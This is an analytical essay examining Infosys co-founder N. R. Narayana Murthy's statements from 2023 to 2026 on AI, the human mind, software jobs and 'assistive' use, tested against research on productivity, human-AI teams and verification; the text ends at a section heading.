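# N. R. Narayana Murthy on human judgment and the limits of automation

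## What has Murthy said about AI and the human mind, and where?

Nagavara Rama Rao Narayana Murthy is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded Infosys, one of the companies that made India a software exporter. Born in Mysore in 1946, he took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur, where he switched from control theory to computer science after hearing a visiting Princeton professor talk about computers over breakfast. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of N. R. Narayana Murthy* (2018), he says he then ran the computer centre at a business school in Ahmedabad, worked on an operating system in Paris, and founded a software company that he closed within nine months because India had so few computers. After about four years at Patni Computer Systems, he and six colleagues started Infosys in July 1981. He left Infosys in 2014 and is now its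 chairman emeritus.

Infosys earns much of its money by writing, testing and maintaining software for clients abroad, work that AI systems now do. IIM Bangalore, a business school that hosted Murthy in January 2026, put the company at about 331,000 employees, $20 billion in revenue (roughly $60,000 per employee) and a market value of $75 billion. Storyboard18's *If you plan to attack some other nation and use AI there* (2023) puts Murthy's own holding at 0.36 per cent after a gift of shares, which would be worth some $270 million at that market value. When he talks about programmers, he draws on half a century of experience in software, though his training was not in machine learning, and his fortune and reputation depend partly on clients still wanting programmers.

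### The terms, and how Murthy uses them

Most of what Murthy says about AI concerns machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To detect fraud, for example, a bank's engineers might give a program a million past payments, each labeled honest or fraudulent, and the program would adjust its internal numbers until its predictions matched the labels. This is called supervised learning because people have supplied the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, and the program looks for structure, for instance by grouping customers who shop alike. The terms refer only to whether the data are labeled, and either kind of algorithm can run with or without close human oversight.

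Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Engineers train these networks both with and without labels. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a deep network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it (researchers often call this self-supervised learning). Developers then train the model further on human examples and ratings. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The model selects a step, such as searching a file or running a program, and uses the result to select the next, with little human input until the task is done.

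Murthy drew the lines differently at TiEcon Mumbai, a conference for entrepreneurs. Press accounts differ on the date, but he almost certainly spoke on Wednesday, 12 March 2025. The organiser's advance notice, ThePrint's *TiE Mumbai announces TiECon Mumbai 2025* (2025), set the event for that day, and NDTV's *Most So-Called AI Things Are Silly, Old Programmes* (2025) also reports that he spoke on a Wednesday. The Tribune published the organiser's closing summary, *TiEcon Mumbai 2025 Concludes with Resounding Success, Championing the 'Dhanda First' Philosophy* (2025), on 26 March.

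Murthy complained that day that it had "become a fashion in India to talk of AI for everything" and that most of what vendors sold as AI was "silly, old programmes". NDTV quoted him as saying that AI has two fundamental principles, machine learning and deep learning. He described machine learning as "nothing but a large-scale correlation" that helps people predict, and said it handles supervised algorithms. Deep learning, he said, imitates the brain, handles unsupervised algorithms, and can create "new branches of programmes or new conditions" and so take decisions.

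Deep learning is usually defined as a kind of machine learning, whether or not the data has labels. A network that learns to find tumours from scans marked by radiologists is deep and supervised. The program that groups shoppers may be unsupervised and use no neural network. Training ordinarily changes the numbers inside a network but leaves the program that runs them unchanged, so the network does not write itself new branches of code. The reporting may account for some of the confusion. Deccan Herald's *'Silly, old programmes...'* (2025) reports that Murthy saw greater potential in "unsupervised data", while NDTV and the organiser both give the phrase as "unsupervised algorithms". But all three accounts include the two-way division, and he returned to it in Bangalore in February 2026. According to The Mainstream's *Narayana Murthy highlights AI's role in driving productivity and new-age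 skills* (2026), he said there that India relied mostly on trainable algorithms based on regression (fitting a formula to past data) and had yet to widely adopt "self-learning" systems such as deep learning.

The slip matters because it affects how he classifies ChatGPT. In a November 2023 interview, covered in Business Today's *Will AI be a giant job slayer?* (2023), he had described machine learning as "a very complex piece of pattern matching" and included large language models in that category. At TiEcon he said that systems using deep learning and neural networks would "mimic human beings better and better". ChatGPT's models are neural networks, so that prediction applies to them too. He set no limit on this progress at TiEcon, which is hard to reconcile with what he has said about the mind almost everywhere else.

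### The record from 2023 to 2026

Most of Murthy's remarks on AI reach the public as a sentence or two of quotation inside a news story. Published transcripts give longer stretches of his own words for two of the 2026 occasions, the interview with Aditya Puri and a talk in Kochi. These are the main occasions on which he compared mind and machine or said how people should use AI:

- April 2023, CNBC. Murthy called the mind the "most powerful imagination machine" and said nothing could beat it. He was willing to use ChatGPT as an instrument for better work, though not as a replacement for people, according to Inc42's *Narayana Murthy Unfazed By ChatGPT, Says Nothing Can Beat Human Mind* (2023).
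- November 2023, Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site. Here the mind became the "most flexible instrument". Business Today also records a hedge: "I may be wrong", he said, before predicting that people who used AI as an aid would solve more complex problems.
- February 2024, the foundation day of the All India Management Association. No computer could compete with the power of the mind, he said, and humans would always make sure that AI did not dominate them. The speech appears in NDTV's *Narayana Murthy Was Asked How AI Will Hurt Job Prospects. His Response*.
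- May 2024, Moneycontrol again. The mind was "the most powerful instrument ever invented by God", and the thing to do with AI was to "tame that beast and make it an assistive tool", in words NDTV took from the interview.
- 12 March 2025, TiEcon Mumbai. Besides his account of deep learning, he said that companies should deploy AI in an assistive manner, to raise productivity without replacing human capabilities, as The Tribune summarised it.
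- 22 December 2025, Techfest, the student science festival at IIT Bombay. Kawale (2025), in *Routine jobs will be lost as new tech gains ground*, reported him as saying that companies which used new technology in an assistive manner would grow, and that the growth would create jobs for people who mastered it.
- 18 February 2026, University of Delhi. Nothing is superior to the human mind, he said, and AI is a "blessing". The Pioneer's *Narayana Murthy urges young people to focus on reskilling* adds that he expected AI to automate low-level tasks and push people towards higher-order thinking.
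- 26 February 2026, a joint Moneycontrol interview with Aditya Puri, the former head of HDFC Bank. The two men had shared a stage at IIM Bangalore on 30 January and probably recorded the interview then. In the transcript, *AI Hype Must Cool Down!* (2026), Murthy says that his own experiments with generative AI had shown him that "a smarter mind" gets better work out of it.
- 3 August 2026, when the news site Rediff republished a Business Standard interview. AI, he told the reporter, "is just another technology produced by the human mind". The interview is by Das (2026), in *N R Narayana Murthy*.
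- 4 December 2026, IIT Gandhinagar. Murthy gave the first lecture in a series named after V. Rajaraman, who had taught him at Kanpur. IANS's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator* (2026) has him urging students to learn to use AI tools and to check what the tools produce.

In nearly all of these remarks, Murthy says that the human mind is superior to any machine and that AI is a tool people should use to do more. He has hardly changed how he words the second point. In 2023 he told his CNBC interviewer that they both had the same ChatGPT, so any difference between their essays would come from what each added to its output. The lazy, he said, would get a C and the smart an A. He made the same argument three years later in his answer beside Puri.

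The first idea is imprecise, because imagination, flexibility and power are different things, and a machine could fall short in one and not in another. He has not said which he means, or how anyone would measure it. He came closest when he defined "learnability", at an anniversary of Infosys's internship programme, as drawing general conclusions from particular cases and using them on new, unstructured problems. Storyboard18's *Infosys' NR Narayana Murthy highlights human skills AI cannot replace* quotes this definition, but Murthy offered it as advice on what makes a professional succeed, and the article does not report him testing a machine against it.

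Murthy also seems to make the comparison less often now, or at least less boldly. "Just another technology produced by the human mind" is a claim about where AI came from, and it would also be true of a calculator, which is better at arithmetic than its makers. In the two reports of the Gandhinagar lecture, by IANS and by Pavithran in *Will AI replace IT jobs?*, he does not rank the mind above the machine, though the reporters may have left such remarks out because jobs were the news that week.

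### What changed: routine software work

Murthy's position on employment has changed considerably more. In the May 2024 interview he called the concern about AI replacing jobs "overblown", arguing that CASE tools, programs that automated parts of software design and coding, had caused the same alarm in the 1970s and then failed on bigger problems. After a convocation in Chennai on 5 February 2025, he conceded that AI may replace certain jobs but said it will create others at a higher level, according to The New Indian Express' *AI will transform jobs, not eliminate them* (2025). At TiEcon in March he said that "certain jobs will be eliminated" but that assistive use would still make the economy grow. In June, however, he told Moneycontrol that "this whole fear that technology will take away jobs is not right", a remark carried in Telecomlive's *Infosys co-founder Narayana Murthy on the impact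 of AI*. Gulf News' *Is ChatGPT the secret behind Infosys founder's 5x productivity boost?* draws on the same interview for his account of preparing lectures five times faster with ChatGPT.

By December 2025, at Techfest, Murthy was describing job losses as something that "we Indians have to accept" whenever a new technology arrives. He said the jobs at risk were routine ones, but he also cited the history of banking. British trade unions, he said, at first opposed the automation of core banking in the 1970s, and the sector later expanded a great deal in India.

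In February 2026, at the 25th anniversary of Ittiam Systems, a Bangalore technology firm, Murthy said that professionals would spend more of their time defining requirements and framing problems "once AI starts coding", as The Mainstream reported. This was a departure from 2024, when he had offered reassurance by pointing to earlier tools' failure on complex work. At the same event he still maintained that technology "will never reduce jobs at the macro level", according to Telecomlive's *Narayana Murthy calms fears over AI*. Rediff's *AI will redefine tech jobs, coding will no longer be core* (2026) reports that his Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani said the same month that writing code would no longer be the central role for technology professionals. Murthy expected the maintenance of legacy software to keep providing jobs, while Nilekani, who noted that many large companies spend 60 to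 80 per cent of their IT budgets on maintenance, saw AI as a way to modernise quickly. If Nilekani is right about the speed, some of the maintenance work Murthy was counting on will shrink.

Murthy made the point most bluntly in April 2026, when he told business people in Kochi that India's "most dangerous old idea" was that cheap labour gave it an edge (transcript, *Cochin Chamber's India Forward Talk Series with N R Narayana Murthy*, 2026). This was a striking claim from the founder of a company that grew by hiring engineers in India to work for clients in richer countries. "AI does not take sick leave," he said. He described an evening visit to the forging shop of a Daimler-Benz factory in Germany, where he saw machines hammering with no worker in sight. The chairman told him that the machines were as precise at 7:30 in the evening as at 7:30 in the morning. "Technology is slowly replacing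 labor", Murthy concluded, and Indians would have to move to work that depends on intellect.

At Gandhinagar in December he applied the point to his own industry. He said AI was increasingly taking over the routine coding, testing and documentation that had employed a large part of India's software workforce. Pavithran attributes this to a release from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, and IANS reports it in nearly the same terms, so it is well supported even though neither puts it in quotation marks. IANS does quote him as saying that the task was "to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job creator". In February he had presented new jobs as something technology could be relied on to bring, but by December he was saying that Indian companies would have to create them through new AI businesses, research and retraining.

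Pavithran writes that Murthy acknowledged that large-scale graduate hiring may not return in the near future, but this is her paraphrase, and IANS mentions only his call to keep recruiting graduates. She does quote his warning, first published in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, that an industry which stops hiring the young "will have no architects ten years from now". He probably would not give that warning unless he thought companies might stop, but his published words don't establish how far he expects hiring to fall, or for how long. He has not withdrawn the claim that technology never reduces employment overall, and a company could hand its routine coding to AI, as he now says is happening, while the total number of jobs in the country kept rising.

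## Does the flexibility of the human mind put it beyond automation?

Murthy's belief that technology never reduces employment overall leans on one episode in the history of software. He told the story most fully in May 2024, and Business Today's *If only we are smart enough* has the longest account of it. He dated the CASE tools and program generators to 1975, and said they fell behind because "the human mind found bigger problems to solve". He has never laid this out as a formal argument. What follows is a reconstruction from that interview and from shorter remarks he made between 2023 and 2026:

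1. People expected CASE tools and program generators to replace programmers.
2. The tools failed on bigger and more complex problems.
3. The human mind moved on to those problems, and the software industry grew.
4. AI is a tool of the same kind. It matches patterns, and the human mind produced it.
5. So AI will not replace the human mind.

Murthy is less certain than that last line suggests. In November 2023 he said "I may be wrong" and set a condition, "as long as we use AI as a tool". The 2024 headline quotes him as saying "if only we are smart enough", but the article doesn't repeat the phrase, so it is unclear what he was referring to. In the same interview he listed jobs that he did expect AI to take, such as driving and running machines in dangerous places like nuclear reactors, so he can't have meant that AI will replace nobody.

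Murthy could have meant that the mind is more capable than any machine, that people will always find new work, or that people should keep the final say. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose a machine is faster than a lawyer at two tasks, drafting a contract in a minute where she needs a day and answering a client's letter in half an hour where she needs an hour. If machine time is scarce, the firm gains most by giving the machine the contracts and leaving her the letters, so she keeps a job, though perhaps at lower pay. Economists call this comparative advantage. Conversely, people could be more capable than machines and still earn nothing if nobody will pay for what they do. The final say also need not belong to whoever knows most. A patient decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows far more about it. The story of the CASE tools is about ability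 and employment, so it is not evidence for or against people staying in charge.

### What happened to the CASE tools

People did make predictions of the kind Murthy remembers, though 1975 is a loose date for them. The idea is older, since IBM brought out its Report Program Generator, which produced business reports from a filled-in specification, in 1959. By the mid-1970s Daniel Teichroew's group at the University of Michigan had a language for stating what a system should do and a program that checked such statements for gaps and contradictions. Teichroew and Ernest Hershey described this system, PSL/PSA, in a 1977 paper, and it matches Murthy's description of tools that did "some requirement definition, some database design". But vendors took up the label CASE only in the 1980s, when most of the commercial excitement occurred. James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers*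 came out in 1982.

His claim that the tools failed on larger problems also has good support. With a typical tool of the 1980s, an analyst drew diagrams of a business's data and procedures. The tool checked that the diagrams agreed with each other, and a generator then filled in templates to produce the database and the routine screens. Programmers still had to write by hand whatever the diagrams could not express. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why this would not scale. Generators did well on tasks like sorting, he argued, because a few parameters describe the task and experts know the rules for picking a method. Most software isn't like that. The hard part is working out exactly what the program should do, and the tools mainly sped up writing it down.

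Brooks's explanation makes Murthy's story more convincing but also limits what it can show. If CASE tools failed because they could not help with the working out, their failure is evidence only about later tools with the same weakness.

The industry did grow afterwards, and Infosys is evidence of that. Code generators did not stop the growth, but that doesn't show that the mind's flexibility caused it. Cheap computers and the internet would have created a great deal of programming work however flexible programmers were.

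### Is AI a tool of the same kind?

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in 2023, Murthy presented AI as the latest in a long line of inventions that began with the wheel. Storyboard18 reported that he told companies constant innovation was their only insurance. His co-founder Nandan Nilekani, by contrast, said at an Infosys event on AI in February 2026 that he had seen many transitions in more than 40 years but would talk less about those than about "why this time it is different", according to the Infosys transcript (2026).

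The people who built a CASE tool wrote its rules, so the tool could handle only the cases they had foreseen. Developers of a language model write a training procedure, and the model learns from data, acquiring some abilities that its developers did not plan and cannot list. A user can give the model a vague request in ordinary English. When run as an agent, it can also test its own code, read the error message and try again. A template-filling generator could do none of this. Language models may still hit a limit, but the limit of the older tools is poor evidence of where it lies.

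Calling AI "pattern matching" does not establish a limit either. The phrase roughly describes how a model works, but Murthy has not shown that a system working this way cannot solve new and complex problems. He also weakened the comparison with code generators when he said in 2025 that deep learning "imitates how the human brain works" (Business Today, 2025).

The remaining remark is that AI is a product of the human mind. So were the calculator and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, yet in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom none of its engineers could have beaten.

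### Bigger problems: the Bun rewrite

If AI were like the CASE tools, it should fail as programs get larger. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to move Bun, his toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun mixed automatic and manual memory management, which makes it easy to cause crashes, and Sumner was tired of worrying about them. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. He discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he is not a neutral witness.

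The supervision took skill. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, called the project "extremely sophisticated" and pointed to its trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults. The job was unusually well defined. The new program had to do what the old one did, and a large set of tests could catch differences, which is why freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* calls the rewrite "mechanical" and "test-suite-driven". In Brooks's terms, people had done most of the working out years before. The rewrite is strong evidence against the idea that AI fails on big programs, but much weaker evidence about programs nobody has specified.

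### Where people were still ahead

Murthy's idea of "learnability" concerns such unfamiliar problems, and he has treated it as something a company can measure. He told Joshi in *Leading by Example and Giving Back to Society* that every applicant to Infosys had to pass a learnability test made up mainly of puzzles. Research on an open question is a much harder test of the same ability.

Several researchers think that what AI can do so far depends on how easily someone can check the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies and says that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that benchmarks made of such tasks leave out much of what research involves. Kirgis and colleagues describe what appear to be the same two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished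 research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan write of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

The distinction fits the Bun rewrite, where tests could catch mistakes, but the cost of checking probably matters too. Developers can run a program's tests thousands of times for very little money, while each trial of a new method for training AI takes time and money. If that expense is part of what holds agents back, cheaper experiments would help them, and part of the human lead is temporary. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

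Work inside AI companies is further evidence that people still matter, though it is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October account. The 88% also includes both changes that an engineer designed and changes where an engineer typed a single correction, and some of the human involvement may reflect company rules more than any weakness in the software.

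*Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives a less cautious account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that the vast majority of people he met at the leading labs coded entirely through AI, and increasingly used it to write the tests and check the code as well. A model called Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs, and he considered this close to the highest score the benchmark could meaningfully measure. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer who writes no code may still spend the day telling an AI system what to do. Murthy predicts this role for people, but he would need to show that they will keep it.

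### Could the prediction ever fail?

If AI learns to do what those engineers now do, Murthy could reply that the mind will move on to harder problems. He could say the same if AI then learned to solve those. As long as "harder problems" just means whatever machines can't do yet, no event could prove him wrong, and a student couldn't use his prediction to choose a career.

A testable version of Murthy's claim would name the new problems in advance and say roughly how many people will work on them and by when. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The group calls the list a first attempt, and the ratings are its own judgements. But if the list were kept up to date, it could be used to test Murthy's claim. If he is right, researchers should keep adding tasks that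 start near 0 and employ a good number of people as AI takes over the old ones. If new tasks were already rated 4 or 5 when they were added, or if the low-rated ones employed only a handful of experts, the human mind would not have moved on to new problems in a way that helped most workers.

The speed of change also matters. CASE tools improved slowly enough for programmers to learn new skills and then use them for years. If AI can learn the next kind of work faster than people can retrain for it, they could keep retraining and still spend little time in paid work. Speaking of "the human mind" in general also obscures differences between workers. When AI takes over routine testing, as Murthy now accepts it is doing, an architect of large systems may well find a harder problem to work on, while the graduate who would have done that testing finds no work.

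### Two other views from India

In a classroom talk that went viral, Prathosh AP, an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, asked his students: if the only goal is efficiency and productivity, why work with people, with all their quirks and limitations, when AI is available? He also asked what our "moat" is, a business term for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. In *A civilisational crisis*, Aravind (2026) interviewed him in October with three of the students whose questions had prompted the talk. Prathosh doubts whether colleges and lectures will still have a point, and he regards the change as a shift for the whole civilisation, while Murthy sees AI as one more tool.

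His question is awkward for Murthy, who nearly always defends human work in terms of output. Murthy says people who use AI well will be more productive and do bigger things. That is a good reason to employ people as long as they add something to what the machine produces. If they stop adding anything, then by the same reasoning there is no reason to employ them. Murthy's answer to the question about the moat is flexibility. The evidence as of 2026 shows that flexibility is a real advantage in open-ended work, but it may not last.

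Sridhar Vembu, co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian business-software company Zoho, was alarmed by AI at first but has become more resigned. In April 2023, the month that Murthy told CNBC he was not much worried about ChatGPT, Inc42 reported on an open letter from Vembu warning the Indian government that AI could endanger millions of jobs overnight. Vembu called AI a possible "harbinger of chaotic and potentially catastrophic consequences for humanity" and wanted international agreement on regulating it.

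By February 2026 Vembu was advising programmers to consider other ways of making a living. Business Today's *I include myself* (2026) quotes him as saying that he wrote "with calm acceptance", but he also warned that whoever owned the AI systems might use them to collect rents and concentrate power. His evidence included a C compiler (a program that turns C source code into instructions a machine can run) that Anthropic had built with AI, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Start Considering Alternative Careers*. Murthy's code generators could not have produced a program that complex. Less than two weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, Vembu said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, adding, "We just don't know where" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Jobs Are Going to Be Created. We Just Don't Know Where*).

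On 29 October he wrote on X that any job done on a computer now runs the risk that one person with AI will do the work of ten. IANS covered the post in *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026). He thought the other nine might find work, because businesses that could never afford a software engineer might now hire one. He still expected a "painful rebalancing".

This is a better argument for new work than Murthy's because it depends on falling prices, not on the mind staying ahead of machines, and it can be tested with figures. If one person does what ten did, customers have to want ten times as much software before the industry employs as many people as before. In 2026, they did not seem to want nearly that much. Business Today's *IT industry isn't creating enough jobs anymore* (2026) reports that Vembu said in August that the IT industry, including Zoho,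 had not generated significant new employment.

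## What does he mean by assistive use, and does it work as he says?

The person Vembu describes, who does the work of ten, is using AI roughly as Murthy recommends. Since 2024 Murthy has urged people to treat AI as an "assistive tool" or to use it "in an assistive manner". He has never defined the phrase, and his examples aren't all consistent. According to Business Today, in November 2023 he named precision surgery and autonomous driving as areas where AI could improve human capabilities. But a surgeon using a robotic instrument still decides where to cut, while a passenger in a driverless car chooses only the destination. Six months later, Murthy included driving among the jobs he expected AI to take.

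His later examples are more consistent. In each, a person sets the task and judges the result, and the machine does some of the work in between. Assistive use in this sense doesn't protect jobs by itself, since a company whose programmers all work this way may need fewer of them.

### The lecture

Murthy gave his fullest example in June 2025. He used to spend 25 to 30 hours preparing a lecture, because he wanted a theme, related sub-themes and a strong message at the end. His son Rohan suggested ChatGPT, and Murthy found he could then "improve the draft" in five hours, he said in an interview covered in NDTV's *From 30 Hours To 5*. He put the gain at "as much as five times", which is slightly low, since going from 25 hours to five is a fivefold gain and going from 30 to five is sixfold.

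Murthy used ChatGPT for much of the drafting, but he still chose the theme and message, worded the request, and revised the draft. He thought the request mattered most. "The smartness is in defining the requirement well," he said, in a remark Gulf News also carried. Brooks had made much the same point about software in *No Silver Bullet*.

The fivefold figure is Murthy's estimate of his own speed, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at timing themselves. Murthy's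 gap is so large that he probably did save time, but it is less clear what he was timing, because "improve the draft" could mean that a draft already existed when the five hours began.

Even a true fivefold gain on one task can be a small gain on a whole job. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on drafting and cuts that time by 80% saves 8% of the week. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which people who used AI chatbots reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

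### Do smarter people gain more?

In Murthy's 2023 example, two students start from the same ChatGPT answer, and the one who improves it gets the A. He attributes the grade to "your own smartness, your own tweaking", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *AI cannot beat the human mind, says Infosys’ Narayan Murthy*. In February 2026 he made the point more generally, saying in *AI Hype Must Cool Down!* that a smarter mind "will get better quality and better level of productivity" from AI. He concluded that young people had no need to worry.

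This could mean that stronger people will still do better work than others when everyone has AI, or that AI will improve their work more than it improves other people's. Suppose a strong student would score 85 without ChatGPT and 90 with it, while a weak one would go from 55 to 78. The strong student still scores higher, but the weak one has gained far more, and an employer now has less reason to pay extra for the strong one.

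Studies of customer service look much like that example. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents at a large American software firm. The firm gave agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at different times. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents sped up only a little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The likely explanation is that the assistant was reproducing the best agents' habits, learned from past chats, in its suggestions to everyone else.

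The Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a stricter test, because it chose at random which customer service agents got the tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that 2,895 of 5,940 agents had an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. On a scale of one to five, access raised customers' ratings by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of agents, 0.19 for the next fifth and 0.08 for the middle fifth. It made no clear difference for the fourth group and lowered ratings for the strongest by 0.28. The strongest agents still had the highest ratings at the end, so Murthy's A student would still have come first.

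Those figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths using four weeks of earlier ratings, and an agent who has just had an unlucky month tends to do better in the next one, with or without AI. The method they describe adjusts for days that were good or bad for everyone, but apparently not for this tendency within each fifth. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the "strongest" were the best of the newcomers. Still, the American study also found a small drop in quality among the top agents.

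On less routine work, stronger performers sometimes do gain more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2023) gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. They found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15 to 20% (the figure differs between drafts), while the weaker ones did about 10% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker owners asked about harder problems.

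Whether Murthy is right also depends on what kind of ability "smarter" refers to. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) describes an experiment where using ChatGPT helped economics students with advanced digital skills but made students with high economics grades do worse on the writing tasks. Being good at a subject and using AI well for it seem to be partly separate skills. This supports Murthy's advice to practise with the tools, but not his idea that the sharper mind gains more from them.

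Together, the studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between workers when the job is repetitive and the tool was trained on good examples of it. AI may widen the gap when users have to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Preparing a lecture, as Murthy did, is the second kind of work, while much entry-level work in software services is the first.

### A person with AI, or AI alone?

The student who gets an A has to improve on ChatGPT's answer. Neither customer-service study can show whether people improve on AI's answers, because neither had a comparison group of chats that AI handled alone. At Alibaba, a chatbot had already tried to settle each case before a human agent saw it.

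In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that did make the comparison, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%.

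In general, pairs gained when the person started out better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. A person who knows birds can tell which suggestions to reject, while someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews will overrule the AI in the wrong places. Results were also better for tasks that involved creating something than for choosing between options, which is encouraging for lecture-writing.

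Later experiments with stronger models give Murthy limited support. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) had 92 doctors decide how to manage patients in written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with the usual reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

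Members of the public did much worse. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong. When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people who looked things up however they liked. Many left out important details when describing symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. Murthy's son was right that people have to ask the right question, but the models in this experiment did best without a person asking.

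The models in both experiments were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. As models improve, people working alone will outperform them on fewer tasks, so the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found suggests people will also add accuracy on fewer tasks. A person and AI together should still do better than either alone in some areas, for example open-ended research, where agents were still failing in 2026. Written test cases also leave out much of what a doctor does, such as noticing that a patient is holding something back.

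### Learning to check

By December 2026 Murthy was giving more weight to checking AI's output. According to IANS, he told students at Gandhinagar that learning to verify what AI tools produce was as important as learning to use them. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* (2026) had warned in August that verification was now the bottleneck and that India was scaling up AI faster than it could check it.

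Checking an AI system's work takes experience. Suppose the system writes a payroll program that works on the sample data but overpays anyone who joins in the middle of a month. A programmer who has fixed that mistake before will look for it, but a new graduate may not know to. People have usually gained this experience through the routine coding and testing that Murthy says AI is taking over. His idea of learnability also depends on this routine work, because young programmers drew their general lessons from particular cases that were mostly routine jobs.

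Even experts don't always check an AI's suggestions well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents followed the suggestions more over time, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work.

Murthy proposes replacing the lost practice with training. Pavithran reports that he wants companies to offer paid apprenticeships in which young engineers use AI tools under experienced mentors. He also wants students to have a strong foundation in mathematics, statistics and logic, to communicate clearly, and to know at least one field well. A graduate who understands statistics can recognize an impossible average without having written the program that calculated it.

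There is some evidence that people can learn while using AI. When the AI assistant in the American call-centre study went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. But they may have learned good replies without learning to recognise bad ones. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2024) tested learning more directly, with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and held back the answers, largely avoided the harm. An apprenticeship in which trainees mostly approve what the AI writes could therefore leave them worse at checking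 it, while one that makes them attempt the problem first might work.

S. Gopalakrishnan, another co-founder of Infosys, has proposed a way to test who can check AI-written code. He told the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026 that engineers should learn to review, debug and certify such code, which may contain errors, security flaws and unintended entry points. He argued that reviewing code takes deeper knowledge than generating it, and that employers could show graduates an AI-written program and ask whether it was fit to deploy (Free Press Journal, *AI Impact On IT Jobs*, 2026). An employer could easily try this by planting known faults in the program and counting how many each candidate found, then giving the same test to apprentices at the start and end of their training.

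The harder problem is paying for the training. Software companies could afford to train graduates partly because clients paid for the routine code that the graduates wrote while they learned. If AI writes that code for less, the company needs another way to pay for the graduates' wages and their mentors' time. A competitor that trained nobody can also hire the graduates as soon as they are trained. Murthy's warning that the industry will run out of architects gives companies as a group a reason to train people, but each company would still be better off if the others did the training.

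## Who should decide, and who should answer for what AI does?

Murthy mostly appeals to duty in answering companies that would rather let others pay for training. He said at Gandhinagar in December 2026 that when AI takes over someone's task, "a company's first duty is to move that person to higher-value work". Pavithran, who takes the quotation from The Times of India, adds that Murthy wants companies to publish each year how many employees they have redeployed. According to IANS, Murthy also said companies must make sure their AI systems are accurate and secure.

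### What employers owe

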